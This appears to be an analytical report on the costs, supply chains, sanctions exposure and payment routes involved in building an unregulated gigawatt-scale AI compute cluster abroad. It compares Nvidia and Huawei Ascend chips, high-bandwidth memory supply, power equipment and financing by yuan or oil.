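| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly dollars | Their biggest AI customers, and American tools | CXMT, in small volumes |
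| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Dollars, euros or yen | GE Vernova is American; the others have large US orders | Dongfang Electric, for smaller turbines |
| Transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy | Dollars, euros or local currency | Large US orders | TBEA, China XD |
| Solar panels and batteries | Jinko Solar, CATL | Yuan or dollars | Some US sales | Many smaller Chinese firms |
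| Cooling | Vertiv, Schneider Electric | Dollars or euros | Vertiv is American; Schneider has a large US business | Envicool |
| Construction | Local and international contractors | Local currency, dollars or yuan | Varies widely | Chinese state contractors |

The builder would have no contract with TSMC or SK Hynix, because Nvidia buys the manufacturing and the memory and sells a finished product. Sanctions on the builder's payments would therefore not reach either company directly. Neither company would risk its American customers for the small revenue from one site. Bernstein estimates that chip manufacturers and memory makers each receive roughly $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt.

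Nvidia has even less reason to take a risk. A $40 billion order would equal about a tenth of its current yearly sales, but Nvidia expects to be short of supply at least until its 2028 financial year ends in January 2028. Although customers' forecasts imply enough demand for its sales to double next year, it plans for growth of about 70 per cent because it cannot make enough chips. If it refuses one buyer, it can sell the same chips to another at roughly the same price. *R* in the earlier inequality is therefore close to zero, because it counts only the extra profit from selling to the risky buyer instead of another.

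The same reasoning applies to gas turbines, although less strongly. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi can invoice in euros or yen, so the payment need not pass through a New York bank. But data-centre builders already wait a long time for turbines, and GE Vernova has been raising its prices, according to The Information. A turbine maker with a full order book loses little by turning down a customer who would expose it to US secondary sanctions.

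### Power equipment and contractors from China

China could supply most of the $15 billion not spent on computers. Its factories make more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and about three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries. TBEA and China XD build transformers for some of the highest-voltage power lines in operation. All of these manufacturers can readily accept yuan.

Gas turbines are the weak point. Dongfang Electric's own G50 produces 50 megawatts, and most of the larger gas turbines that Chinese companies build depend on foreign designs or parts. With the 14 per cent allowance for cooling and other losses, a gigawatt of servers needs 1.14 gigawatts of electricity. That would take 23 G50s running at full output, plus a few spares to cover repairs. A plant with so many small turbines is awkward to run and burns more fuel than one with a few large ones, but it could power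 the site. Chinese manufacturers also make 1,000-megawatt steam turbines, which would suit a country with coal.

Solar power would avoid the need for Western turbines. In January 2025 Masdar, a state-owned energy company in Abu Dhabi, announced a project to supply one gigawatt around the clock from 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. It put the cost at about $6 billion and chose Chinese suppliers for the panels and batteries. A cluster would need a somewhat larger project, a sunny site and a lot of land. Still, $6 billion is about an eighth of Foxconn's total, so choosing solar would not make the cluster unaffordable.

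Chinese contractors have the skills to build all this, but sanctions could hurt even those with few American sales. PowerChina does little work in the United States, but customers and lenders in Africa and the Middle East often pay companies like it in dollars, and an SDN listing would put that business at risk. A big state contractor might therefore leave the cluster to a small subsidiary or a provincial company, much as China's large banks left Iranian business to Bank of Kunlun. The smaller company would have less experience and might struggle to finance its own purchases while it waited for the builder to pay.

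### Huawei's chips on paper and in use

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the Ascend 950DT is its most advanced model in late 2026. According to Epoch AI, it performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists Nvidia's newest chip, the Rubin, at 17,500 trillion, or 17.5 times the Huawei figure.

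DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published more encouraging results for inference, which means running a trained model. One 950DT reached 30 to 40 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. Chinese media compared DeepSeek's data with Nvidia's published tests and put the 950DT slightly ahead of the older H200. This seems plausible for inference, which often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on how quickly it can do arithmetic. But DeepSeek and Nvidia may have tested under different conditions, and DeepSeek had tuned its software for the Huawei chip.

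Training is a bigger problem. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for a model called R2 on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese laboratories were still training largely on Nvidia chips in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Huawei says systems built around the 950DT, which are mainly for training, are still being tested and should ship in quantity around the turn of the year. An unregulated cluster of Huawei chips could serve existing models to many users long before it could reliably train a frontier model.

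Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 system can link up to 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. The numbers are not directly comparable, because any chip in the Nvidia rack can communicate with any other at full speed, while messages between distant chips in the Huawei system share connections that may become congested. Tom's Hardware points out that a larger number of weaker chips also uses more electricity for the same work. A Huawei cluster with the computing power of a one-gigawatt Nvidia cluster would therefore need more than one gigawatt, and larger contracts for turbines, transformers and cooling.

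### The price of a Huawei chip

Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's B300 would offer about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the 950DT, assuming the 950DT was priced at about $20,000. That price now looks much too low. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had raised its indicated price to more than 250,000 yuan, about $36,800.

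Repeating the sum with the new price, and keeping Epoch AI's estimate of $40,000 for the B300, gives

(13,500 ÷ 40,000) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 36,800) ≈ 6.2

where 13,500 and 2,000 are the chips' speeds in trillions of 4-bit operations a second. Nvidia's advantage per dollar is thus about six times on arithmetic. On memory speed the two had looked equal, and Nvidia now offers nearly twice as much per dollar. Its own prices may have risen too, which would reduce both gaps.

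### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Because each Ascend chip is weaker, Huawei's output amounts to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts the company's expected revenue from the chips at $12 billion.

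The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Washington restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. Before then, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of the year's production shows how Huawei has stretched the supply:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
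|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 320,000 of the chips are 950DTs, and only three-quarters of those use Chinese HBM. A teardown of the 910C also found processors made by TSMC. An "all-Chinese" cluster that included older Huawei chips would therefore contain a good deal of Taiwanese and Korean hardware, most of which Huawei obtained through stockpiling or smuggling.

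The dependence will continue into 2027. Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, will reportedly still get much of its memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026). Huawei has designed its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but has not disclosed who will make it or whether it can be mass-produced. On the grey market, HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, has begun making a more advanced version, but only on a small scale.

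If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI's confidence intervals are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's. The forecast is probably weaker on CXMT's growth, since faster expansion or better yields at CXMT would directly raise Huawei's output.

### Would Huawei sell abroad?

In September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand in China and had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way". It supplies limited quantities to a few countries. Two months later Huawei began selling the 950 series in South Korea through local partners, according to *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026), a Russian article citing the trade publication DigiTimes. Both accounts can be true if the Korean sales are small.

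Malaysia has considered the older 910C for a government project worth about $494 million, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. At the current price of about 110,000 yuan per chip, that would buy at most 30,000. Huawei has also bid to build a data centre for Egypt's government, and Washington responded by preparing a counterbid. A rival offer uses less US political capital than sanctions, and it may work better on a government that cares more about getting computers than about whether they are Chinese.

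Huawei also rents out computing. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei's cloud business would offer Ascend 950 clusters to customers worldwide from 30 November. A site in Shantou, China, already processes requests from abroad, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. It cost 1 billion yuan, enough for at most 4,000 of the chips. A foreign customer who rents needs no construction contracts, but the computers remain in China under Chinese law, so renting would not provide a cluster outside regulation.

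### Why Washington objects even to Chinese chips

In May 2025, BIS warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says that Huawei or its manufacturers probably developed or produced the chips in breach of those controls. If so, General Prohibition 10, the rule against servicing illegal goods, covers anyone who knowingly deals with them. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) quotes the rule's list of forbidden acts, which includes buying, storing, using and financing.

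The guidance named the 910B, 910C and 910D. The 950 series came later, but the presumption covers any advanced Chinese chip above the performance limits in the export rules. On this view, a bank that knowingly finances a purchase of 950DTs in yuan breaks the same rule as one that finances smuggled Nvidia servers.

BIS has few penalties left to impose on Huawei, and Chinese banks finance Ascend purchases at home without any known penalty. The warning should matter more to the other companies at a foreign site. A Malaysian telecoms operator with Nvidia servers elsewhere, or a European firm that installs the cooling, could lose access to American goods for working with Huawei chips. Malaysia's interest in the 910C, which the guidance names, suggests that the warning alone does not always deter a government.

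### Nvidia chips, paid for in yuan

Paying in yuan would help very little with a purchase from Nvidia itself. If the builder is an unlisted local company in a country such as Paraguay, Nvidia can generally sell to it without a licence, and both sides may as well use dollars. Once Washington sanctions the builder, the chip contract is the first to fail, because Nvidia is an American company and has to stop selling to it in any currency.

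A reseller outside the United States might take yuan and ignore the ban, but it would struggle to supply enough servers. Prosecutors say Super Micro's broker and his associates diverted $510 million of servers to China in about three weeks, which is less than a sixtieth of the $32.4 billion order. Even if smugglers sustained that pace, they would need more than three and a half years to fill the order.

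The builder's best chance is to take delivery before any order. Suppose half the racks arrive before Washington acts. Each Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, so the site would have about 128,000 Rubin chips. Each has about 8.8 times the speed of an H100, which gives

128,000 × 8.8 ≈ 1.13 million H100 equivalents

Epoch AI puts Huawei's entire 2026 production at about 880,000. On paper, half of one Nvidia cluster would have more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei makes this year. A sanctions order that arrives after the first large deliveries would leave the builder with much of what it wanted.

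The shortage of Nvidia chips makes such a race harder to win. Nvidia has let some investment-grade customers pay for large purchases over longer periods, but a new company building in an obscure jurisdiction is unlikely to get those terms. It would probably have to pay early and wait behind Amazon and Microsoft, and Washington could issue an order at any time between payment and delivery.

The turbine contract would be the next at risk if the builder had chosen a Western manufacturer. The builder could replace that order with Chinese equipment, with some redesign, as Rosatom did with its switchgear. It has no equivalent substitute for the Rubin chips.

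### An all-Chinese cluster, paid for in yuan

Replacing every American supplier removes most of Washington's direct control over sales. Payment is also much easier, since Huawei and the transformer makers can spend yuan at home, and Huawei already operates under US export restrictions. The chip contract still fails first, in this case because Huawei cannot make enough chips.

DeepSeek's inference results allow a rough estimate of how many Huawei chips it would take to match Bernstein's $35 billion site. The site costs about $5.9 million per rack, so it holds some 5,900 racks, or 427,000 Blackwell chips. If a Huawei 950DT does 30 to 40 per cent of the work of a Blackwell chip, 1.07 million to 1.42 million would be needed. At 250,000 yuan each, they would cost $39 billion to $52 billion, compared with the $13.7 billion that Bernstein allows for Nvidia's chips.

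| Site to match | Ascend 950DTs needed | Years of output at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt of Blackwell, by inference tests | 1.07–1.42 million | 3.3–4.4 |
| One gigawatt of Vera Rubin, by 8-bit speed on paper | about 4.5 million | 14 |

The last column assumes that Huawei sells every 950DT to this one customer, but DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. UDN reports that some companies that ordered in the autumn of 2026 will have to wait about a year, until the second half of 2027. A foreign buyer with no political support would presumably wait longer. An Ascend chip also takes around eight months to go from raw wafer to finished product, compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

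The builder could settle for a smaller site with 160,000 of the chips, which would cost about $5.9 billion. It would provide 11 to 15 per cent as much inference as the one-gigawatt Blackwell cluster, but could still run existing open models for a very large number of users. The builder could pay for the chips in instalments that one mid-sized Chinese bank might handle.

In principle, an all-Chinese cluster should become easier to build over time. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030. Matching a full gigawatt of Vera Rubin would take the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, between an eighth and a fifth of that year's production, which a determined buyer might obtain. Nvidia would be several generations further on by then, so a cluster that would count as powerful in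 2026 would be ordinary in 2030.

Chinese banks are the second weak point, because those willing to serve a sanctioned site are mostly too small to lend tens of billions. But Huawei has no chips to supply, so the problem of how to send it $40 billion matters little for now.

### An all-Chinese cluster, paid for by a state in commodities

A government with oil or copper could copy Iran's arrangement, in which a Chinese buyer pays Chinese contractors for the oil it receives. The arrangement could cover the turbines, transformers, panels and construction. It suits an all-Chinese site better than a mixed one, because every supplier can collect its money in China.

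Paying in oil does not increase the supply of HBM, though. As in the yuan version, the chip contract is the first to fail, and here it depends even more on Beijing. Every 950DT that goes to a foreign state is one that DeepSeek or ByteDance cannot have, and China has many oil suppliers but far too few AI chips. A government that wanted a large share of Huawei's output would need to offer something China could not easily find elsewhere, such as a military base, a rare mineral or political support.

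The oil contract comes under strain next if the site is large. The chips cost $39–52 billion and the rest costs $15 billion, for a total of $54–67 billion without a power station. The table uses the earlier prices of $65 a barrel on the open market and $56 with the discount Iran has accepted.

| Site | Cost | Oil needed at $65 | Oil needed at $56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 Huawei chips only, paid over two years | $5.9bn | 124,000 barrels a day | 144,000 |
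| Full match for a Blackwell gigawatt, paid over four years | $54–67bn | 570,000–710,000 | 660,000–820,000 |

Iraq's agreement with Sinosure, by comparison, involves 100,000 barrels a day. A medium-sized exporter could pay for the smaller set of chips. The full site would take roughly two and a half to four times Gabon's entire oil output, so only a major exporter could afford it. Such a country usually has access to banks and American chips, and it would put that access at risk. A state under heavy sanctions has less to lose, but it would probably have to sell its oil at the discount.

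A fall in the oil price would be another danger. If oil sold for $50 instead of $65, the state would have to ship 30 per cent more to cover the same bill. China could insist on the extra barrels before sending the remaining chips, and the buyer would have no other supplier.

### Repairs, spare parts and the next set of chips

A cluster's builder has to keep paying after the site is running. Wccftech reports that the hardware in Foxconn's one-gigawatt site loses nearly $8 billion in value each year, about six times the cost of its electricity. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of a Blackwell site, including the capital it ties up, at $8.5 billion. That figure falls to about $7 billion if the computers last seven years and rises to $13 billion if they last only three. Buying replacements requires a willing seller and a working payment route, just as buying the original chips did.

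Hardware faults begin as soon as a cluster starts running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days, according to its 2024 paper on the model. At that rate, the 256,000 chips in Foxconn's one-gigawatt cluster would have about 21,000 such faults a year. Many need only a restart, but some need a new part. An owner cut off from Nvidia could buy spares in advance or take working parts from broken racks, but the cluster would gradually lose capacity as these ran out.

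This gives sanctions a second chance to work. If Washington acts too late to stop the first delivery from Nvidia, it might still prevent the owner from replacing the chips four or five years later. But the owner would have the cluster until then, and whatever harm Washington feared from it could easily happen in the first year, so blocking replacements is a poor substitute for stopping the first delivery.

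The effect on competition comes sooner. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. The company's finance chief gave a figure of 30 times on the August call, presumably for work that especially suits the new chips. Even at the lower figure, a sanctioned owner with a gigawatt of Blackwell would soon face rivals able to do the same work with less than 200 megawatts. The old chips would keep working, but their output would cost much more to produce than that of rivals.

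Huawei could keep supplying an all-Chinese site, provided that Beijing agreed and the memory was available. The 960DT, which Huawei plans to release in early 2027 with double the performance, would help an owner with room for new racks. But a shortage affects spares as well as new systems. A customer whose 950DTs failed in 2027 would need chips that other buyers had already waited a year to receive.

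The power plant also requires regular payments. A gas turbine that runs all day needs new blades and combustion parts every few years, so if its manufacturer withdraws after construction, the plant can become unreliable even when no one interferes with the computers. Chinese solar panels and transformers need far less from their makers once installed. An owner who expects sanctions during the life of the site may care more about this difference than about the purchase price.
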